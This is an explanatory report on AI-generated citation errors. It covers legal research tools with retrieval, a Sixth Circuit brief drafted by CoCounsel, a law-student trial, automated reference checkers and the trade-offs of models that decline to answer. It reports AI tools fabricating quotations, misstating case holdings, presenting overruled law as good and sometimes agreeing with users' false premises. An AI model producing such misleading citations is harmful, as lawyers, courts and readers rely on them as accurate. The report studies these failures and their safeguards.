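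Comparing circuits within Florida would also help. Some already had disclosure or certification orders, which the new rule replaced, and others had none, so the comparison could show whether the old orders had any effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 filings in each of two groups, and more for a comparison across states.

Testing the effect of sanctions is harder, because lawyers everywhere read about the same cases. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so researchers could compare briefs filed before judges known for severe sanctions with briefs filed before more lenient judges in the same courthouse. To study reoffending, they could audit all filings by sanctioned lawyers from the year before and the year after the sanction, and compare them with filings by lawyers who were only warned for similar errors.

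Such an audit is possible but expensive. Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to investigate the filings of the five lawyers named on the two motions. The investigation covered every filing with citations since April 2023 in their Alabama federal cases and in their cases before the federal appeals court. Butler Snow concluded that the two motions were an isolated event.

Researchers would also need an accurate list of which courts had which rules, and when. The law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a tracker of court orders on AI that could be a starting point, but its dates need checking. It lists *Johnson v. Dunn* under July 2024, a year before Manasco issued the order.

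## Checking tools, retrieval and models that decline

Courts tell lawyers to check their citations, but software can now do some of the checking, and some models avoid the problem by answering less often. To judge how far these safeguards help, we need to know what a complete check involves. It has four steps:

1. **Does the source exist?** The checker searches for it by name and by number, in a database or index that should contain it.
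2. **Do its details match?** The checker compares the authors or parties, title, year, volume, page and identifier with the source's own record.
3. **Does it say what the writer claims?** The checker reads the relevant part and finds any quotation in the text.
4. **Is it still good authority?** In law, the checker finds out whether a later decision has overruled the case, and whether it comes from a court that the judge has to follow.

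Following the steps in this order saves work, because the checker confirms that a case exists before trying to read it. The first step catches fabricated citations, the second altered references, and the third misused authorities. The fourth catches real cases that the writer describes correctly but that are no longer good law.

Software can do most of the first two steps. A person has to check whatever the search can't find, since it may be a real source that isn't indexed.

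The third step needs a reader. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should examine each claim together with the authority offered for it, because a real citation can be attached to a claim it doesn't support. Expert readers also make mistakes or disagree. In one study of legal research tools, a second expert graded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and gave the same grade to about 41.

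For the fourth step, American lawyers use citators, services that track how later decisions have treated a case. A citator marks the case the lawyer looks up, but the problem may be in an earlier decision which that case discusses. The AI tool Lexis+ AI once answered a question about abortion law by citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned. But the tool relied on that decision's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The citator gave *Reynolds* a positive symbol, so only someone who read *Reynolds* and knew about *Casey* would have noticed the error.

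### Legal research tools with retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a collection for relevant documents, then give them to the model along with the question. The model can then answer from those documents instead of from what it learned in training. In 2023 and 2024 the big legal publishers marketed RAG as a cure for invented cases, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

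Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested those promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which a peer-reviewed journal published in 2025. They assembled 202 legal questions, taking 40 from existing question sets and writing or adapting the rest. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they couldn't pick ones the tools were known to fail. They then put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two products from Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), and GPT-4 without retrieval, and graded every answer by hand.

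An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused, gave something irrelevant, or left an important point without a citation. The last column excludes incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
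| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real sources, so the figures of 17% to 33% are not rates of invented cases. In several cases, Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the court had held. It also stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented one California case as good law while citing the decision that had overruled it. Invented material was rarer, but Westlaw's tool made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

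The tools failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often after it had retrieved relevant documents. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, at 47% of its hallucinations.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which left readers with no citation to check for the claims most likely to be wrong. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations the citator had flagged but kept the sentences that depended on them.

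Twenty-two of the questions had false premises. Ten asked for a case holding the opposite of what a real case had held, and ten asked for something absurd, such as a case in which a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels. The last two concerned Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed.

The tools were more accurate on questions with a false premise than on any other kind. When asked for a case showing that government negligence can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI replied that intentional interference can violate it but negligence cannot, and cited cases for both points. Agreeing with the user's mistake accounted for 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 3% of Ask Practical Law AI's and none of Westlaw's. This is encouraging for anyone who misremembers the law, but the test was lenient to cautious tools because it counted a reply that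 the tool could find nothing as correct. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of these questions.

The question about the invented judge most closely resembles the example of the tenant's lawyer and the dissent that Judge Harlow never wrote. When asked for Judge Wilgarten's notable opinions, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. The search had probably matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff's surname. A model without retrieval might have invented a case, but with retrieval the user got a real case with a false description, which passes the first step of the check and fails the third.

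These results are dated, because Magesh and colleagues ran the tests between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon afterwards. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for that reason. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates do not estimate how often the tools failed in ordinary use.

### Newer systems and a real appeal

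Tests from 2026 suggest that retrieval still leaves many errors of substance, although they cover systems that researchers built themselves, not the products lawyers buy. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compared eight combinations of search method and model. The best used GPT-5, while those using Llama 3 8B, a small and fairly old model, hallucinated in up to nearly half of their answers. Most errors were single unsupported claims in otherwise sound answers, which are easy to miss in a quick read.

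*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) used Canadian case law to test finding documents separately from writing answers. When Google's Gemini was given the right documents, 58% of its answers were accurate. When the system had to find the documents itself, accuracy fell to 43%. Its score for keeping to the documents it was working from barely changed, from 78% to 77%. A system can therefore follow its sources closely and still give a wrong answer because it retrieved the wrong documents.

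*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming figures. It tested 18 legal agents with search tools on Chinese law, and between 89% and 99% of the runs contained at least one error. These rates don't describe everyday legal research, because "error" covered 27 types, from an invented statute to a skipped reasoning step, and because, for questions with fixed answers, the researchers kept only those that six other models had failed on every attempt. The benchmark is useful for comparing agents and finding their weak points.

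The Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) involved a newer commercial product, Westlaw's AI platform CoCounsel. Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer, had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the opening brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges first became suspicious because the file he submitted was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

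Every authority the judges queried existed, but three quotations were fabricated. The brief also claimed that in *United States v. Washington* the court had reversed a longer sentence given for the defendant's leading role, when the court had upheld it. It said there was no evidence in *United States v. Anthony* that the defendant had directed anyone, when he had conceded that he had. Howe accepted that the AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked them properly.

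All of these citations would have passed an existence check, but reading the two decisions would have exposed the errors. The judges cited Magesh and colleagues when they warned lawyers to learn a tool's weaknesses even if a trusted company sells it. This one brief shows that products a lawyer could buy in August 2025 still made the kinds of errors found in 2024, though not how often CoCounsel makes them.

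### A randomised trial with law students

The finished document matters most, because a good tool can still lead to a bad brief if it makes its user careless. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured the finished work of 127 law students at Michigan and Minnesota. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval. The researchers randomised which tool went with which task.

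LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports a total of three hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, a retrieval tool, and 11 in work done with o1-preview. According to an earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as students using no AI, so the tool apparently added none.

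The counts are small, with 3 hallucinations for Vincent AI and 11 for o1-preview. If every student finished, they produced 254 pieces of work with each tool, and the rates were about 1.2 hallucinations per hundred pieces with Vincent AI and 4.3 with o1-preview. If the two tools were equally risky and the errors were independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. The students also had no client, opponent or judge, and both tools date from 2024.

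The trial also shows why people may accept some risk. Both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six tasks, and o1-preview improved it more, partly by deepening the legal analysis. A firm that compared the two only on hallucinations would miss that benefit. The evidence on whether either tool improved accuracy was mixed.

### Copying the record so that the model never writes it

A model with search can find the right paper and still garble its details when writing the reference. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* describes a system in which the model doesn't write the reference. The user types a fragment such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The model searches DBLP, a catalogue of more than six million computer science publications, selects a record and passes its identifier to a small program. The program fetches the record from DBLP, saves it to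 a file and gives the model only the file's location.

In the test with 104 obscured references, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in three ways: with ordinary web search, with DBLP search but writing the references itself, and with DBLP search and direct copying. The results are averages over three runs.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, direct copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, every main detail correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
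| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Details false | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

When using web search, the model sometimes replaced an unusual name with a more familiar one, changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad". Copying names directly from a database prevents this kind of error, provided the database is right.

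It did not reduce the share of wrong papers, which was about 16% of the results with or without it. A fragment like "Chaki ieee25" fits several publications, so the system can return a flawless reference to a paper the user didn't mean. Checking that the paper exists and that its details are correct would not catch this. The proposed remedy is to show the user the candidates and ask which one they meant, but the test didn't allow that.

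This is the most direct evidence on how to handle correct but incomplete recall, and it supports using a specialised database rather than general web search. It is much weaker evidence about false recall, because every paper in the test existed and was in DBLP, and the requests apparently left out details without adding wrong ones. Someone who asks for a paper that doesn't exist might be told that nothing was found, or might get a correct reference to the nearest match, as the user who asked about Judge Wilgarten did.

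### How automated checkers work

Other programs check references after someone has written them. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that splits a reference into title, authors, year and identifiers, then searches for the closest real publication in arXiv, three large scholarly indexes and, if those fail, the web. A language model compares the reference with the best candidate and gives it a score from 0 to 10. The program classes a reference as accurate if it scores 7.25 or more, as fabricated if it scores below 1.25, and as a real work with wrong details if it scores in between. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, a second model reviews the case.

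To test CiteCheck, the researchers took 982 genuine physics references, left 356 unchanged, and had GPT-4o-mini alter 300 and replace 326 with invented ones. They used 190 of the resulting references to set the two cut-off scores and the other 792 for the test. CiteCheck classified 88.9% of the test references correctly. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and worked examples, got 83.2% right. Without search or examples it got 70.1%, so web search accounted for much of the improvement.

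CiteCheck did best on complete fabrications and worst on small changes to real references, which are hard to tell from legitimate variations in style. The test was easier than real life in some ways, because one small model wrote all the fakes and 85% of the original references pointed to arXiv, where papers are easy to find.

In *CITEANCHOR*, published in October, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) tested the CiteAnchor system on mistakes from real documents. The system first decides whether a reference is to a paper, a book or a web page, because each needs different searches. It then labels each detail as confirmed, contradicted or missing from the record. The last label matters because a gap in a database is not evidence against a reference. Finally, it decides whether the whole reference is real or fake. Replacing these stages with one overall judgment by the same model on the same evidence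 sharply reduced performance.

The test set contained 3,356 references, of which 467 were fake, including real works cited with seriously wrong details. CiteAudit is a rival checker. Its developers compiled the set and supplied the figures in the CiteAudit and GPTZero rows.

| Checker | Fakes caught, of 467 | Real references flagged, of 2,889 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAnchor, using GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 | 54 | 88% |
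| CiteAudit, using Gemini 3 Flash | 444 | 149 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna alone, without search | 120 | 54 | 69% |
| GPTZero | 338 | 1,358 | 20% |

CiteAudit missed 23 fakes to CiteAnchor's 89, but it wrongly flagged almost three times as many real references. Neither is clearly better unless both use the same model, in which case CiteAnchor has a clear advantage. GPTZero flagged nearly half of the real references, so its staff had good reason to check the NeurIPS citations by hand before publishing a count.

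CiteAnchor also suggests corrections for the references it flags. Tong and colleagues examined 423 of the fake references and could trace 252 to a single real work. In 185 of those 252, only the author names were wrong. For the 171 that couldn't be traced to a single work, the right response is to flag the reference as wrong without offering a replacement, since a plausible guess would add a second error. CiteAnchor gave the right correction, or rightly withheld one, in 74.7% of the 423 cases.

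### Why most alarms can be false

An automated audit can be wrong about nearly everything it flags, as the withdrawn first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* was. The corrected version used stricter matching and read the references from the authors' source files, which removed most of the garbled text. Its automatic stage still marked 49 references as probable fabrications, but only five of them were fabricated. It rated the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

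Nine of the 13 fabrications combined a real paper's subject with invented authors and a changed title or venue. Two of these carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number seemed to confirm them. Comparing author names works only if the search finds the real paper. Five of the nine had titles too altered for that, and the audit found them because a person read the entries.

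Even a much better checker would raise many false alarms, because fabricated references are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.39% of arXiv references were hallucinated in August 2025. Suppose a checker catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. Both rates are assumed for illustration, and the second is better than any result in the table above.

Out of 100,000 references, 390 are fabricated, and the checker flags about 370 of them. It also flags 996 of the 99,610 real ones, so only about 27% of its roughly 1,366 flags are correct.

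The same checker is far more trustworthy where fabrication is common:

| Source of the references | Share fabricated | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers, August 2025 | 0.39% | 27% |
| Manuscripts that arXiv rejected | 2.2% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's literature reviews in Linardon and colleagues' test | 19.9% | 96% |

A checker is therefore most useful to the author, straight after a chatbot has supplied the references. By the time a paper reaches a journal, most of its references are real and most of the flags will be mistakes. An honest author with 40 real references would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent, so rejecting flagged papers automatically would be unfair. It is better to pass flagged references to human reviewers, as two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, did after automated checks in 2026, according to Tong and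 colleagues.

In the arXiv example, the checker misses about 20 of the 390 fabrications, so only about one in 5,000 of the references it passes is fabricated. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the cited paper exists, but it doesn't show whether the paper supports the claim.

### When a model declines

A model that often declines will usually invent fewer references, but it will also give fewer real ones. Suppose one model answers all of 100 requests, with 80 real references and 20 invented ones, and another declines 50 and gives 45 real references and five invented ones. The second model gives 15 fewer invented references and 35 fewer real ones, so it is the better choice if an invented reference does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a missing one.

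Whether a model that declines is the better choice depends on the user. Someone who looks up every reference loses a few minutes to a fabricated one and may prefer a model that answers more, while someone who will paste the answer into a brief should prefer one that declines. But people who don't check have little reason to choose a cautious model, so its developer would have to make that choice for them.

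Tools and models that often decline can still be unreliable when they do answer. Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were wrong in some way, and one in five of the references that Claude Opus 4.8 supplied did not exist. Users need a model that declines in the right cases, so a test should report both the share of requests that produce an invented reference and the share of supplied references that are false.

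### A better reply to partial recall

A model asked for a half-remembered source has better options than inventing a reference or refusing to help. The lawyer mentioned earlier, for example, asks for the 2016 appeal in which Judge Harlow dissented on retaliatory eviction.

A good reply would first list the judge, year, dissent and topic as the lawyer's unconfirmed recollections, so that the lawyer doesn't mistake them for the model's findings. The model would then search for all the details together and, if that failed, drop them one at a time. A search without the year might find a dissent from 2013, and one without the judge might find the right case with a different judge dissenting.

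Finally, the reply would report what the search found, with links, and what it did not find. It might give the 2013 dissent as a possible match, state that the search of the database found no 2016 dissent by Judge Harlow, and ask whether the lawyer might be thinking of a different judge. It would not supply a citation for the 2016 case.

When a search finds nothing, a model should report "I found no such dissent in this database" rather than "there was no such dissent," because the search may not support the broader claim. A model that treated every such search as proof would reject many true premises, as Gemini did when Wang and colleagues had it check presuppositions about cancer. A model should also report when a search didn't run. The corrected *Phantom Citations* audit kept "not found" and "not checked" apart for the same reason.

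Each part of this reply has some support. Searching a specialised database works well for incomplete details, asking the user is the obvious response to an ambiguous fragment, and withholding a doubtful correction is part of CiteAnchor's design. But no published test seems to have compared the whole reply with an ordinary one on recollections that are correct, partly wrong or false. The reply could also fail if the user insists, since models that reject a false premise at first often accept it later.

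### Ranking the safeguards

A tool that is accurate in a laboratory test may not reduce the number of false citations that reach courts and journals, because people may not run it or may trust it too much to read the source themselves. This ranking therefore puts measures with evidence from finished work first and orders the rest by laboratory results.

| Safeguard | Steps it covers | Laboratory evidence | Evidence from finished work |
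|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieval from a curated database | Mainly existence | Few invented sources, but many errors about what real ones say | One randomised trial, with small counts |
| 2. Copying records directly | Existence and details | No false details in three runs of 104 requests; about 16% wrong papers | None |
| 3. Automated checkers | Existence and details | Good results on hundreds to thousands of references; many false alarms where fabrication is rare | Two conferences have used them, with no measured effect so far |
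| 4. Models that decline | Existence | Fewer inventions in some models, but many lost references | None |
| 5. The fuller reply to partial recall | Existence and details | Some for its parts, none for the whole | None |

The gap between first and second place is narrow. Direct copying worked better than retrieval did in any of the legal tests, but nobody has measured its effect on submitted papers. Asking several models and keeping only the references they agree on would rank below the checkers, since it also discards obscure real papers. The table omits rules that make people certify their citations because there is no laboratory evidence for them and nobody has measured their effect on filings.

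A conference could fairly easily produce the missing evidence on whether checkers reduce fabricated references. It could send a checker's report to a random half of its authors before the final version is due, then check all the published references by hand. If 6% of papers would otherwise contain a fabricated reference, about 750 papers in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3%.

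None of these safeguards reliably covers the third step, so somebody still has to read every cited source, and a lawyer also needs a citator for the fourth. Reading is hard to rank against the other safeguards because researchers treat a careful human reading as the right answer when they test them, and nobody has measured how many false citations a busy lawyer or author misses. Software can save some of the reader's time by confirming that sources exist and that their details match. In *Farris*, Howe spent six hours adding to the draft, which was more than enough time to read *Washington* and *Anthony*.
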